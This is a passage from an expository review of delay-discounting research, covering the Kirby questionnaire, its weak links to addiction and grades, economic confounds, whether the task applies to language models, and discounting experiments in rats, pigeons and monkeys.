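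### Addiction, grades and other conduct

Madden and Begotka (2003) describe why choices between $54 and $55 might be related to heroin use. A drug can be thought of as a smaller, sooner reward, so a person who discounts steeply may be more inclined to take it at the expense of something better later.

*Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011) combined 64 comparisons of delay discounting between people with an addictive behaviour and controls, with 56,013 participants in total. About 16% of the comparisons used the MCQ. The pooled difference was small (d = 0.15), and results varied greatly between comparisons.

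A few very large studies dominated that average because the main analysis gave more weight to more precise comparisons. One compared 10,178 daily drinkers with 32,685 other people using a single question about £75. MacKillop and colleagues then removed the large studies that had used only a few questions. The remaining 57 comparisons, with 3,329 participants, gave a d of 0.58. The difference was larger in clinical samples than in nonclinical ones, such as heavy drinkers without a diagnosis.

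*Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* (Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues, 2021), a preregistered review of 78 studies of behavioural addictions, reports a larger effect for gambling. The last column below again assumes bell-shaped distributions with equal spread.

| Groups compared | d | Chance that a random member of the addiction group has the higher k |
|---|---|---|
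| Addictive behaviour and controls, all 64 comparisons | 0.15 | 54% |
| The same, 57 comparisons with similar methods | 0.58 | 66% |
| Clinical samples only | 0.61 | 67% |
| Nonclinical samples only | 0.45 | 62% |
| Gambling disorder and controls | 0.82 | 72% |

The jump from 0.15 to 0.58 calls for caution. Excluding the single-question studies is reasonable because one question is a crude measure, but those studies were also the largest, and small studies are more likely to be published when they find an effect. MacKillop and colleagues checked for this bias and judged its influence minimal to moderate, depending on the group of studies. They also counted some participants more than once. One study of 15 people with many symptoms of alcohol-use disorder and 14 with few appears three times, once for each band of the MCQ. Because the bands agree closely, the second and third entries add little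 evidence. The direction of the difference is well established, but its size is less certain than the tiny p-values make it seem.

Comparing patients with controls also leaves out most of the people in between. *Steep delay discounting and addictive behavior* (2017), a meta-analysis of studies that treat addiction as a matter of degree, reports a pooled correlation of only 0.14 between discounting and addictive behaviour. The two therefore share about 2% of their variation (0.14 squared). Discounting correlated more strongly with the severity of an addiction than with how much or how often people used the substance. The correlation did not differ detectably between kinds of addiction or between ways of measuring discounting.

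Measurement error weakens any correlation, but it is not the main reason that the link between discounting and addictive behaviour is weak. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the discounting test has a reliability of 0.83 and the addiction measure one of 0.80 (an assumption), the corrected correlation is 0.14 / √(0.83 × 0.80) = 0.17. Even after this correction, discounting accounts for only about 3% of the variation in addictive behaviour.

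The same pattern appears well beyond addiction. Bartels, Li and Bharti (2023) tested a large sample twice and examined more kinds of behaviour than earlier researchers had. Most behaviours correlated modestly with time preference, and the correlations varied widely. Bartels and colleagues also asked experts on time preference to predict the results. The experts anticipated some of the differences between behaviours but systematically overestimated the correlations, which is a good reason to be wary of confident claims about what a high k implies.

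Kirby, Winston and Santiesteban (2005) reported in *Impatience and grades* that students with higher discount rates had lower college grades. This result is useful because it concerns an outcome other than drug use, but the correlation doesn't show that impatience lowers grades. For example, students who need paid work may choose the immediate money and also have less time to study.

The order of events is a little clearer for drug use. The PhenX Toolkit cites research by Audrain-McGovern and colleagues to support the claim that discounting can predict who will start using substances. If so, drug use can't explain the whole difference in discounting between users and controls, although heavy use may still add to it.

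### Real and hypothetical money

Most researchers who use the questionnaire never pay participants the rewards they choose. They rely on earlier comparisons in which people discounted real and hypothetical rewards at similar rates. The PhenX Toolkit, for instance, reports "considerable evidence" that the two kinds of reward give very similar results and cites an experiment by Lawyer and colleagues (2011) with nicotine-dependent and non-dependent participants. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, a study of college students, justifies its use of hypothetical money in the same way.

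The experiment by Lawyer's team compared hypothetical rewards with "potentially real" ones. The 1999 heroin study also used potentially real rewards, but little money depended on any one answer. Participants had a one-in-six chance of winning, and only one of the 27 answers was paid out, so any particular answer had a one-in-162 chance of being paid. In expectation, the extra dollar in the choice between $54 and $55 was worth less than a cent, and the extra $54 in the choice between $31 and $85 was worth about 33 cents. A participant who thinks it through should still answer each question as if it were the one to be paid, because her answer has no effect otherwise. Someone who is tired or in a hurry may not think it through, whether the rewards are real or hypothetical.

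Average rates can also stay similar while some individuals' rates change, as long as those who become more patient balance those who become less patient. This hardly matters for comparing groups.

The agreement between real and hypothetical choices is a finding about people, who have earned, spent and waited for money and can draw on that experience when a question is imaginary. Researchers can also check people's hypothetical choices by paying out some of those choices. They can't do this with a respondent that can't own or spend money, and findings from smokers and students can't replace the check.

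### Screening out careless answers

Researchers commonly exclude anyone whose consistency score is below 75%. *Prediction of delay discounting in intertemporal decisions by future thinking* applied this cut-off, following Kaplan and colleagues (2016), to 114 adults aged 22 to 50, and none of them fell below it.

How strict a 75% consistency cut-off is depends on how the researcher computes consistency. To pass, at least 21 of a person's 27 answers must agree with the assigned k. If the scorer fits a separate k to each band and averages the three results, about 25% of people who answered at random would pass. If the scorer fits one k to all 27 answers, fewer than 4% would. Readers therefore need to know which score a paper used to judge how well its cut-off excludes random answers.

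All 114 people passed, which even under the lenient version is good evidence that very few answered at random. The chance that four people answering at random would all pass is only about 1 in 250.

The rule doesn't catch people who are consistently careless, such as someone who always ticks the same box or who misreads every delay as hours but otherwise answers sensibly. This weakness is tolerable with human volunteers, because most read the questions as the researcher intended and the exceptions have little effect in a large sample.

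### Ranking people and interpreting a single k

The figures above allow a rough estimate of how precise one person's score is. If the twofold gap in the 1999 study was about 0.55 standard deviations, one standard deviation corresponds to multiplying k by about 3.5. With a retest correlation of 0.83, the 95% margin of error for a single score is then a factor of about 2.8 in either direction. A person who scores 0.010 might have a long-run average anywhere from 0.0036 to 0.028. That range is much wider than the gap between the average heroin user and the average control, so a researcher can't tell from the score which group the person resembles.

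The questionnaire would be no better at screening for addiction. Suppose 10% of a population has an addictive disorder, their average k is higher than other people's (d = 0.61), and a clinic flags the 10% with the highest scores. About 23% of the people flagged would have the disorder, which is more than twice the base rate, but the rest would be false positives.

These errors largely cancel when researchers average over many people. The evidence therefore supports using the questionnaire to rank people within a population and to compare groups who understand the questions in the same way. It gives much less support to claims about an individual, and none of the studies tested whether the score means the same thing for non-humans.

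In people, k may predict drug use because both depend on how much a person cares about the future, or because both depend on income, schooling or trust. Whatever the link is, one can't assume that it exists in a language model. Similarly, shoe size is highly reliable among primary-school children and predicts their reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. A shop-window mannequin's shoe size can be measured just as precisely, but it predicts nothing about reading because the link through age is missing.

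The small size of the human effects is another reason for caution. If the average heroin user differs from the average control by only two answers out of 27, a model could differ from people by that much just because it interprets a few questions differently.

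## What else decides a choice between two sums of money

Economists have a more basic objection to treating k as a measure of time preference, which is that money is not consumption. In their models, people discount utility, which comes from eating, resting or watching a film on a particular day. The questionnaire offers dollars, and the recipient may not enjoy anything on the day the money arrives. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review of the field, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020) call such tests "money earlier or later" tasks and argue that the answers depend partly on factors other than time preference.

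Cohen and colleagues calculate that, in the standard model of saving over a lifetime, a 20-year-old who wins $100 would spend about $5 more per year, or roughly one cent more per day. Receiving the $100 a month later would barely change her spending, so her choice between the two dates reveals little about when she wants to enjoy things.

### Borrowing and saving

Someone who can borrow and save at the same interest rate should take whichever sum is worth more at that rate and spend the money whenever she likes. Even a very impatient person with a credit card at 24% a year should choose $80 in 30 days over $54 today. She can spend $54 on the card now, repay $55.07 out of the $80 and keep almost $25.

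Two people with identical time preferences can get different scores if one saves at 4% and the other owes money on that card. Offered $78 today or $80 in 162 days, the saver waits, because he could turn $78 into only $79.38 by then. The debtor takes the $78, because paying off that much debt now would save her $8.31 in interest. Over the whole questionnaire, he always waits and gets the lowest possible k, 0.00016. She takes the immediate sum in the two questions in each band that reward waiting least, and gets 0.00063, or 23% a year. Her k is four times his entirely because of the interest rates they face, and that gap is wider than the twofold one between heroin users and controls.

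Many respondents must be ignoring the credit market when they answer. If everyone took it into account, the questionnaire would measure interest rates, but Frederick and colleagues point out that the discount rates researchers infer are far above market rates. They add that credit limits can't explain why someone with several thousand dollars in a 4% account would prefer $100 today to $150 in a year. This rules out market interest rates as the explanation of those respondents' answers, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is time preference.

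Coller and Williams proposed a partial remedy in 1999, treating a person's answers as informative only when the implied rate lies between the rate she earns on savings and the rate she pays on loans. Cubitt and Read showed in 2007 that this isn't enough. A person might prefer $20 of extra consumption next week to $15 of extra consumption today and still choose the $15 today, because she can spread the money over both weeks.

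### Other reasons to take the money today

Extra money usually becomes less useful the more of it one has. A person who is indifferent between $40 today and $100 in 30 days has a k of 0.05. Suppose her enjoyment rises with the square root of what she spends, she spends each payment on the day it arrives, and she spends nothing else. The $40 is then worth 6.32 units of enjoyment and the $100 is worth 10, so the k for enjoyment is 0.019. If she also spends $50 a day from other sources, the corrected k is 0.038. The size of the correction therefore depends on what other spending the researcher assumes she has in mind.

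*Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) made such a correction for Danish adults. Participants chose between gambles as well as between payment dates, and their caution about gambles indicated how quickly extra money became less useful to them. The correction lowered the estimated discount rates significantly. Cohen and colleagues put the average at about 10% a year, compared with 28% in an earlier Danish study that assumed every dollar was equally useful. The two studies used separate samples, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

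The diminishing usefulness of extra money exaggerates discounting. It can't create discounting in someone whose circumstances stay the same, since she would still enjoy the larger sum more, but it can in someone who expects to be richer. By the same square-root rule, a student who lives on $30 a day and will have $120 a day from a job next month gains 3.7 units from $54 today and only 3.2 from $80 in 30 days, so she takes the $54 even without any time preference.

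Doubt about payment has a similar effect. If a respondent thinks there is a 5% chance that the later $80 will never arrive, it is worth $76 to her on average, less than the $78 she can have now. If she thinks the payer has a 1-in-200 chance of disappearing each day, she will act like someone who discounts exponentially at half a per cent a day, and no choice between money now and money later can distinguish the two. Keren and Roelofsma (1995) offered one group 100 florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% took the immediate sum. When another group had only a 50% chance of receiving either sum, 39% chose the immediate one. Frederick and colleagues note that the magnitude effect would have raised this share. Plausibly, the first group found the immediate payment attractive partly because it was certain.

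Collecting the later payment may also cost money. A respondent with no time preference might receive today's money on the spot but have to spend $4 on bus fares to pick up a later payment. She would deduct $4 from every delayed reward and take the larger amount. Her k would be 0.00025 in the large band, 0.00063 in the medium band and 0.0016 in the small one. The fares alone would produce what looks like a strong magnitude effect, with small rewards discounted at six times the rate of large ones, because $4 is a bigger share of $25 than of $85.

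Moderate inflation affects only a few questions. If prices rise by 8% a year, $80 in 162 days will buy what about $77 buys now, so a respondent who thinks about prices takes the $78. The next question up the scale offers 14.5% a year, which is still worth waiting for. High inflation matters much more. The respondents in an experiment by Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil (1989) had lived with three-digit inflation, and the cover story was that a "financially solid" institute was "temporarily short of funds". The inferred discount rates ran from 9% to 60% a year. Frederick and colleagues think doubt, inflation and similar factors may explain these rates entirely.

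Finally, a respondent may need the cash. If she is $50 short on the rent and faces a $40 late fee, getting $54 today also saves her the fee, so it is worth $94 to her, more than $80 next month. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) found that low-income participants' present bias differed before and after payday in choices about money, but not significantly in choices about work. Krupka and Stephens (2013) examined the answers of 1,194 people surveyed between 1972 and 1974. The return people required for waiting fell when their household finances improved, but it rose by 35 percentage points over the period. Krupka and Stephens attribute the rise to inflation and changing finances, which is more believable than people across the country suddenly becoming less patient.

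### Offering work or food instead

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by replacing money with something that people experience at a known time. In *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015), participants planned how much work they would do in future weeks. Some could revise the plan when the time came, and they tended to postpone work. The same experiment included choices about money. Cohen and colleagues report a β of 0.97 for money and 0.90 for work, which means that participants marked down later payments by only 3% for not being immediate, and later work by 10%.

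Experiments with food and drink give similar results. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had people choose a snack a week in advance and again when it was time to eat. They picked an unhealthy one 51% of the time in advance and 83% of the time when they were about to eat. McClure and colleagues (2007) offered thirsty participants a squirt of juice or a better one five minutes later. About 40% chose the earlier squirt when it was available immediately, and about 20% when both were delayed by another 20 minutes.

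People also generally discount food and drink more steeply than money. When Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2010) compared chocolate with money, the two discount rates shared only 12% of their variation. A k from the Kirby questionnaire can therefore overstate or understate a person's impatience. Doubt about the later payment or a need for cash can make a patient person look impatient, and someone who waits for $80 may be unable to wait for chocolate.

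Experiments that use work or food instead of money have problems too. A participant who eats ice cream in the laboratory may skip her afternoon snack, and one who does an hour of dull work may rest afterwards. Either adjustment partly offsets what the experimenter arranged. The second scoop may also be less enjoyable than the first, so researchers still need to correct for the declining value of each extra unit.

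### The case for money tasks

Defenders of money tasks can reply that people don't treat a small experimental payment as part of their lifetime wealth. In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018) explain why this matters. If participants compare the offers with market interest, their choices reveal only the interest rates they face. Their choices reveal how they discount if they consider each one in isolation, without thinking of market rates.

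There is good evidence that people neglect market interest even when the stakes are high. During a reduction in the US armed forces, more than 60,000 people had to choose between a lump sum and yearly payments. A typical offer was $22,283 now or $3,714 a year for 18 years. The yearly payments were the better deal for anyone who discounted at less than about 17.5%, and the interest rate was then 7%. Yet more than 90% of enlisted personnel and over half of the officers took the lump sum. Cohen and colleagues add that the yearly payments came with a continuing tie to the reserves, which some may have wanted to avoid.

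But people who consider each choice in isolation may still not spend the money when it arrives, and the usual calculation of a discount rate requires that they do both. Andersen's team found that their model fitted best when they assumed that people spent payments on the day they received them, although they had already assumed this about winnings from the gambles. More direct evidence against this assumption comes from an experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in which participants could have a check immediately or a larger one two weeks later. More than half of those who took the immediate check waited more than two weeks to cash it, by which time they could have had the larger one.

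A more modest defence is that k is useful for prediction whatever it measures. Chabris and colleagues (2008) related discount rates to behaviour such as smoking, exercise and saving. The median correlation was tiny, accounting for 0.5% of the variation, but discounting predicted behaviour at least as well as age, sex or education did. When they combined behaviours into an index, discounting accounted for about 10% of the variation. This is a fair defence of using k to predict human behaviour, but it doesn't explain what k measures.

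### Comparing amounts and delays directly

A respondent may choose without working out what the later sum is worth to her now, though all the explanations so far assume that she does work it out. In attribute-comparison models, people compare the two amounts with each other and the two delays with each other, then weigh the results. Ericson and colleagues proposed a model in 2015 that uses four comparisons: the difference between the sums in dollars and as a percentage, and the difference between the delays in days and as a percentage.

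Suppose a respondent gives waiting one point for each extra $10 and one for each 20% increase, and takes away one for every ten days of delay. She waits if the total is above zero. (In the Kirby questionnaire, the earlier payment is always today, so the percentage difference between the delays is the same in every question and can be left out.)

| Choice | Points for dollars | Points for percentage | Points for delay | Total | Answer |
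|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $78 today or $80 in 162 days | 0.2 | 0.1 | −16.2 | −15.9 | today |
| $55 today or $75 in 61 days | 2.0 | 1.8 | −6.1 | −2.3 | today |
| $54 today or $80 in 30 days | 2.6 | 2.4 | −3.0 | +2.0 | later |
| $31 today or $85 in 7 days | 5.4 | 8.7 | −0.7 | +13.4 | later |

Her 27 answers match those of the six respondents compared earlier, including the hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.01, but she never works out what $80 in 30 days is worth to her now.

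Ericson's team fitted several models to a large set of money choices and tested each on choices left out of the fitting. Their model and a similar one by Read and colleagues predicted these choices better than the usual discounting models did. Wulff and van den Bos (2017) objected that fitting one set of weights to a whole population gives attribute models like these an unfair advantage, and recommended fitting each person separately. Cohen and colleagues replied that separate fits are difficult when each participant has answered only a few questions.

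The effects of wording are harder to explain with discounting models. People choose more patiently when the experimenter gives the date of the later payment instead of the number of days until it, or states that taking $10 today means getting $0 next week. In three experiments by Read (2001), people required a 40% higher return for waiting when he divided an interval into parts than when he presented it whole. A fixed discount function predicts no such difference. But if people compare the numbers they see, the way those numbers are presented could easily affect their choices.

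Earlier questions also affect the choice. According to Frederick and colleagues, answers tend to drift towards the discount rate that would make the two options in the first question equally attractive. The Kirby questionnaire opens with $54 today or $55 in 117 days, which should nudge people towards patience.

### The same list for a language model

The confounds that distort a person's k can't affect a language model through its own circumstances. The model has no savings or debts, buys nothing and owes no rent, so it has no interest rate of its own to compare with the offer. Extra dollars can't become less useful to it, and it has no bus fare to pay. Late payment isn't a risk either, because the model won't be paid.

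Inflation, distrust of promises, savings rates and running out of money before payday can still affect a model's answers, because people write about them in its training data. A model might convert each offer into a yearly return and wait if the return beats a benchmark it has picked up from this material. A benchmark of 5% would give it a k of 0.00016, and a benchmark of 10% would give it 0.00025. The difference could come entirely from the interest rates that were common when its training texts were written. The economists' objection may thus apply better to models than to people, since a model can easily do the interest calculation that most people neglect.

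Researchers can look for such influences by adding facts to the prompt, for example that prices double every year, that the payer is nearly bankrupt or that collecting the money costs $4. If the answers change as they should, the model can take these facts into account for whoever the prompt describes, but this doesn't show that the model itself has anything to lose.

Of the explanations for people's choices, attribute comparison applies most readily to models, because it requires only the numbers in the question. A program could use the points rule above without representing money or time.

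Waiting differs more between people and models than any of the confounds do. A person who chooses $80 in 162 days has to live without the money until then. For a model, the delay is only words in the prompt, and its computation stops once it has answered. If the user returns to the conversation after 162 days and the new text doesn't mention the date, the model processes the same input as it would have a second later.

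In the economists' model, a discount rate applies to the utility that someone gets at a particular date. For people, the step from money to utility is uncertain, but researchers can study it with gambles, as Andersen's team did. Researchers could give a language model the same gambles, fit a curve and calculate a corrected discount rate. But that calculation would assume that the model enjoys spending the money, and the model never spends it.

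Telling the model who is choosing doesn't establish that the chooser can collect the money. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) adapted tasks from human experiments and varied the decision maker's identity and location. Models built for reasoning chose later options when the prompt encouraged a focus on the future, but adapted only partly to different identities and places. They also report that models which reasoned correctly about time took a future-oriented view for themselves as AI decision makers. Since an AI decision maker in a prompt can't collect the money either, this may show only which answers the models associate with such a character.

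A model could in principle have a time preference about something other than money, such as whether a user gets help today or next month, all else equal. Choices between $54 and $55 don't test that. A developer could give an AI agent a real stake by offering it 10 minutes of computing time now or 20 minutes after the next stage of its task. But the better choice would depend on what the agent could do with 10 minutes now, just as a person's choice between two sums can depend on what she could earn by investing the smaller one.

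## How discounting is tested in animals

Psychologists measured discounting in pigeons and rats long before anyone measured it in language models. Animals can't read an offer of $54 today or $55 in 117 days, so experimenters have them experience the options, often hundreds of times, until their choices stabilize. Researchers still disagree about whether the results measure the animals' patience.

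### The standard task

*Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a version of the test in which a rat has two levers. One delivers a food pellet immediately and the other delivers two pellets after three seconds. On many trials only one lever is available, which forces the rat to sample both options. These forced trials are mixed with choice trials, in which both levers are available and the experimenter records which one the rat presses.

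Procedures vary between studies. In *Methylphenidate, but not citalopram, decreases impulsive choice in rats*, each session began with six forced trials, and the rats then chose between 10 microlitres of water after half a second and 30 microlitres after 2 or 10 seconds. The monkeys in *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* had to learn symbols for the size and delay of each reward. A red target meant 0.4 ml of apple juice, a green one meant 0.26 ml, and the number of yellow dots around a target gave the wait in seconds.

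To estimate k, the experimenter needs an indifference point, where the animal values both options equally. *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* explains that experimenters usually find it by changing either the amount or the delay from trial to trial. The classic method is the adjusting procedure that James Mazur published in 1987 along with his hyperbola. His pigeons chose between a small helping of grain after a fixed delay and a helping three times as large after an adjustable one. Trials came in blocks of four, two forced and two free. The delay to the larger helping grew by a second if a pigeon chose that helping on both free trials, and shrank by a second if it chose the smaller one on both.

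This procedure also tests the shape of the curve. If the small reward comes after d seconds and the large one after D seconds, a hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when

1 / (1 + kd) = 3 / (1 + kD), which gives D = 3d + 2/k

For an exponential discounter, the same calculation gives D = d + (ln 3)/k. Suppose a pigeon is indifferent between the small reward after 1 second and the large one after 5. If the experimenter then increases the small reward's delay to 10 seconds, the hyperbolic model predicts that the pigeon will wait up to 32 seconds for the large one, and the exponential model predicts 14. Mazur found that D grew faster than d, as the hyperbolic model predicts. According to Stevens (2017), his equation became the standard hyperbolic model in research on people and animals.

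When trials are repeated, an animal that takes the small reward can get to the next trial sooner, a problem that a one-off questionnaire doesn't have. In *Effect of Schedule-Induced Behavior on Responses of Spontaneously Hypertensive and Wistar–Kyoto Rats*, rats chose between one pellet immediately and three after a delay that rose to 36 seconds, with 10 seconds between trials. Ignoring the time it takes to press a lever, the small option gives six pellets a minute. The large option gives fewer once its delay exceeds 20 seconds, and only 3.9 a minute at 36 seconds. A rat that switches to the single pellet may therefore be feeding efficiently. The experimenters dealt with this by ending each session after 60 choices, so the larger option always gave more food in total, but this would affect a rat's choices only if the rat learned that sessions had a limit.

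Most experimenters instead add a pause after the reward. Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013) explain in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting* that the pause is meant to stop animals from taking the immediate reward just to reach the next trial. The pause is longer after the smaller, sooner reward, so every trial takes the same time. An animal then gets the most food by always choosing the larger reward, so choosing the smaller one looks like discounting.

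### Seconds and months

Animals tested this way appear extremely impatient. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports that a reward typically loses half its value when delayed by 1 to 5 seconds, and lists monkeys, apes, pigeons, rats and guppies among the animals tested.

| Respondents | k | Delay that halves the value |
|---|---|---|
| Typical animals, including pigeons | 0.2 to 1 per second | 1 to 5 seconds |
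| Four rhesus monkeys | 0.38 to 0.77 per second | 1.3 to 2.6 seconds |
| Rats in one experiment | 0.081 per second | 12 seconds |
| A person who scores 0.01 on the Kirby questionnaire | 0.01 per day | 100 days |

The monkeys are from an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden, described below. The rats are from *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails*, which reports k with a minus sign. The sign must be a matter of notation, since the rats valued the reward less as the delay grew.

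Animals of the same species can differ widely. In *Relationship between impulsivity, hyperactivity and working memory*, four of 40 rats stopped preferring the larger reward when it was delayed by just 5 seconds, while most still preferred it at longer delays. Some apes will wait for minutes. In *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, chimpanzees chose the larger reward on 64% of trials when the delay was one minute and 55% when it was two. Bonobos chose it on 55% of trials at one minute and 47% at two.

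Taken literally, the table means that money takes over four million times as long to lose half its value for a person as juice does for a monkey with a k of 0.5 per second, but the two figures come from different tests. The monkey is thirsty, gets juice, waits through every delay and chooses hundreds of times a day. The person imagines a payment, which may never arrive, and carries on with daily life during the delay.

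The main argument for comparing species at all is that their curves have the same shape. Vanderveldt, Oliveira and Green (2016), in *Delay Discounting: Pigeon, Rat, Human – Does it Matter?*, conclude that a hyperboloid describes discounting well across species and situations. A hyperboloid is a hyperbola with an extra exponent:

V = A / (1 + kD)^s

This is good evidence of a common pattern, but it makes k harder to compare between animals. When s is 1, a reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k. When s is 0.5, that delay is 3/k, so two animals with the same k can differ threefold in how long they would wait. Experimenters have also generally failed to find the magnitude effect in pigeons and rats, although it is one of the most dependable findings in people, so species can share a discounting curve and still choose differently.

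### Animals that misjudge the pause

Making trials equally long only works if the animal takes the pause into account. A monkey might choose between 97 microlitres of juice after 1 second and 175 microlitres after 4 seconds. Each trial lasts 6 seconds including the pause, with 1 second between trials.

| Time the monkey counts | 97 µl after 1 second | 175 µl after 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole 7 seconds | 13.9 µl per second | 25.0 µl per second |
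| Only the delay and the second between trials | 48.5 µl per second | 35.0 µl per second |

A monkey that tries to get as much juice per second as possible but doesn't count the pause picks the smaller, sooner reward. It looks impulsive even though it doesn't discount at all.

Its choices even follow Mazur's curve. If c is the time it counts in addition to the delay, it ranks rewards by

A / (D + c) = (1/c) × A / (1 + D/c)

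This is the hyperbola with k = 1/c, multiplied by a constant that doesn't affect the choice. With c = 1 second, the experimenter would report a k of 1 per second. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* also points out that maximising the rate of reward produces what looks like hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic curve is therefore weak evidence that an animal values a reward less because it is delayed.

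*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes two designs that Blanchard and colleagues used to test this in monkeys. In the standard design, the delay and the pause together took 6 seconds. In the other, the pause was the same whichever reward the monkey chose, and the experimenters set it to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 seconds. An animal that only discounts the next reward would ignore the length of the pause. In the example above, a monkey that counted all the time correctly would switch to the larger reward once the fixed pause exceeded 1.7 seconds, and one that registered only a quarter of the pause would switch at 6.9 seconds.

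Blanchard and colleagues fitted a model in which monkeys maximise their long-term rate of reward. In both designs, the estimated pause was shorter than the real one, so the monkeys seemed to take the pause into account but underestimate it. They also chose the larger reward more often when the experimenters made the pause more noticeable. This is hard to explain with a fixed k, because the amounts and the delays before reward had not changed.

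The estimate depends on the model. If monkeys discount as well as count time, fitting a model without discounting could make them appear to underestimate the pause. The effect of making the pause more noticeable is better evidence because it doesn't rely on the assumption that monkeys don't discount.

Researchers had known for decades that animals neglect delays after a reward. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* argues that this doesn't prove, as many had thought, that animals fail to maximise their long-term intake, since they may be unable to learn how long those delays are. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* explains the neglect by proposing that attention takes effort, so an animal tracks time more precisely when it can influence the outcome and has little to gain from timing a pause that it can't shorten.

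### Monkeys that forage

If k measures a monkey's time preference, it should predict what the monkey does in another task that trades time against juice. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) tested this with four male rhesus monkeys that alternated between two tasks within each day.

In the choice task, the monkeys picked one of two coloured bars by looking at it. The bar's colour showed the amount of juice, from 75 to 212 microlitres, and its height showed the delay, up to 6 seconds. The bar shrank during the wait, and a pause kept all trials the same length. Three of the monkeys had done the same kind of task in an earlier study, and the fourth completed 10,067 training trials.

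The foraging task simulated feeding on a bush that slowly runs out of berries. A monkey could "stay", which took 0.6 seconds and gave a reward of 333 microlitres the first time and about 22 microlitres less with each further stay. Or it could "leave", which gave no reward and took 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds depending on the day, but reset the reward for staying to 333 microlitres.

According to foraging theory, an animal should leave when the next reward would bring less juice per second than it could average by moving on. If leaving takes 8 seconds, the best plan is to take about nine rewards first, counting only the programmed delays and the one second between trials. A steep discounter would take more, because leaving delays the next drink. For example, a monkey with a k of 0.5 that compared only the next reward from staying with the next reward from leaving would take 12.

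The monkeys came close to the best plan. After excluding outliers, which were probably accidental departures on the first trial, Blanchard and Hayden found that three monkeys stayed slightly too long and one did not differ detectably from the optimum. The average gap was at most 0.19 on their standardised scale. All four monkeys left much earlier than their k from the choice task predicted, by 0.67 to 1.07 on the same scale. The foraging equation therefore predicted their behaviour much better than k did, even though it had no parameter to fit to that behaviour.

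Blanchard and Hayden also checked whether a monkey stayed too long on days when its k was high. The correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.24, and none was significant. This is weaker evidence than the difference in patience, because each monkey had only 12 to 30 sessions and its k may have varied from day to day mostly by chance. The two monkeys with the highest k were the two that overstayed most. With four animals, this would happen by chance one time in six, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the choice task at least ranks monkeys correctly.

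Other tasks also give results that don't match k. In *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, monkeys preferred sequences of rewards that improved over time, which would require negative discounting, although the same monkeys had positive discount rates in the choice task. Blanchard and Hayden cite a study of capuchin monkeys in which delay choices correlated only weakly with performance in an accumulation task, where food piles up until the animal reaches for it. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* distinguishes choosing to wait from continuing to wait while the immediate reward stays within reach. The standard task and the Kirby questionnaire test only the initial choice.

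In *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, Carter, Pedersen and McCullough (2015) similarly found in two experiments that people made better decisions when the format resembled foraging than when they chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. A task that suits the chooser poorly can therefore make even people seem more impulsive.

In his review *Time discounting and time preference in animals* (2016), Benjamin Hayden argues that the standard task doesn't measure time preference. Animals may be trying to get as much as they can but have a poor understanding of the pause after each reward, and their curves may resemble human ones only by coincidence.

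The best evidence against the idea that animals underestimate the pause after a reward comes from *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*. In one experiment, eight rats foraged with a pause of either 3 or 12 seconds after each reward. The longer pause made staying less worthwhile, and the rats left about 1.4 rewards earlier. They still stayed too long in both conditions. If they had underestimated the pause, they should have overstayed by more when it was longer, but the experimenters found no such difference. The rats also showed similar time preferences when foraging and when choosing between two rewards.

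Animals' neglect of the pause therefore can't explain every case of apparent impatience. The rat result is evidence against Hayden's conclusion as a general claim about animals, but it doesn't make the four monkeys' k values any more reliable, since those values failed to predict the same monkeys' behaviour minutes later.

### Waits that people sit through

Animal and human tests differ in both the length of the waits and how subjects learn about them, since animals experience short waits and people read about long ones. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these two differences in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*. They tested 63 students in Shanghai on three tasks over five sessions.

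The first task used no language. A student could take four coins immediately or choose a later offer, which she heard as a pulsing tone. A higher pitch meant more coins, and a slower pulse meant a longer wait. If she chose the later offer, she watched a clock until the coins arrived. The second task had the same kind of wait but described the offers in writing. The third also used written offers, but with delays measured in days, and it paid out one randomly chosen answer after the stated delay.

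| Tasks compared | Correlation of log k | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Tones and written offers, both in seconds | 0.79 | 62% |
| Written offers in seconds and in days | 0.61 | 37% |
| Tones in seconds and written offers in days | 0.40 | 16% |

Replacing tones with words changed the ranking of students less than replacing seconds with days did. The correlation was lowest between tones with delays in seconds and written offers with delays in days, the comparison that most resembles the gap between a rat's lever and the Kirby questionnaire. Some of the agreement between tasks also came from their shared appearance. When Lukinova and colleagues gave 25 other people the written offers in a plainer format, with key presses instead of a mouse, the correlation between tones and written offers in seconds fell to 0.42.

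The values of k differed greatly between tasks. An average student's coins lost half their value after about 33 seconds in one written task and about 52 days in the other, about 137,000 times as long. In the tone task, this took about 25 seconds, only 9 to 19 times as long as for Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys. Much of the apparent difference between people and animals therefore also appears within the same people when the task changes. The payments also differed between tasks, but Lukinova and colleagues calculate that a gap of about four orders of magnitude remains after adjusting for their size.

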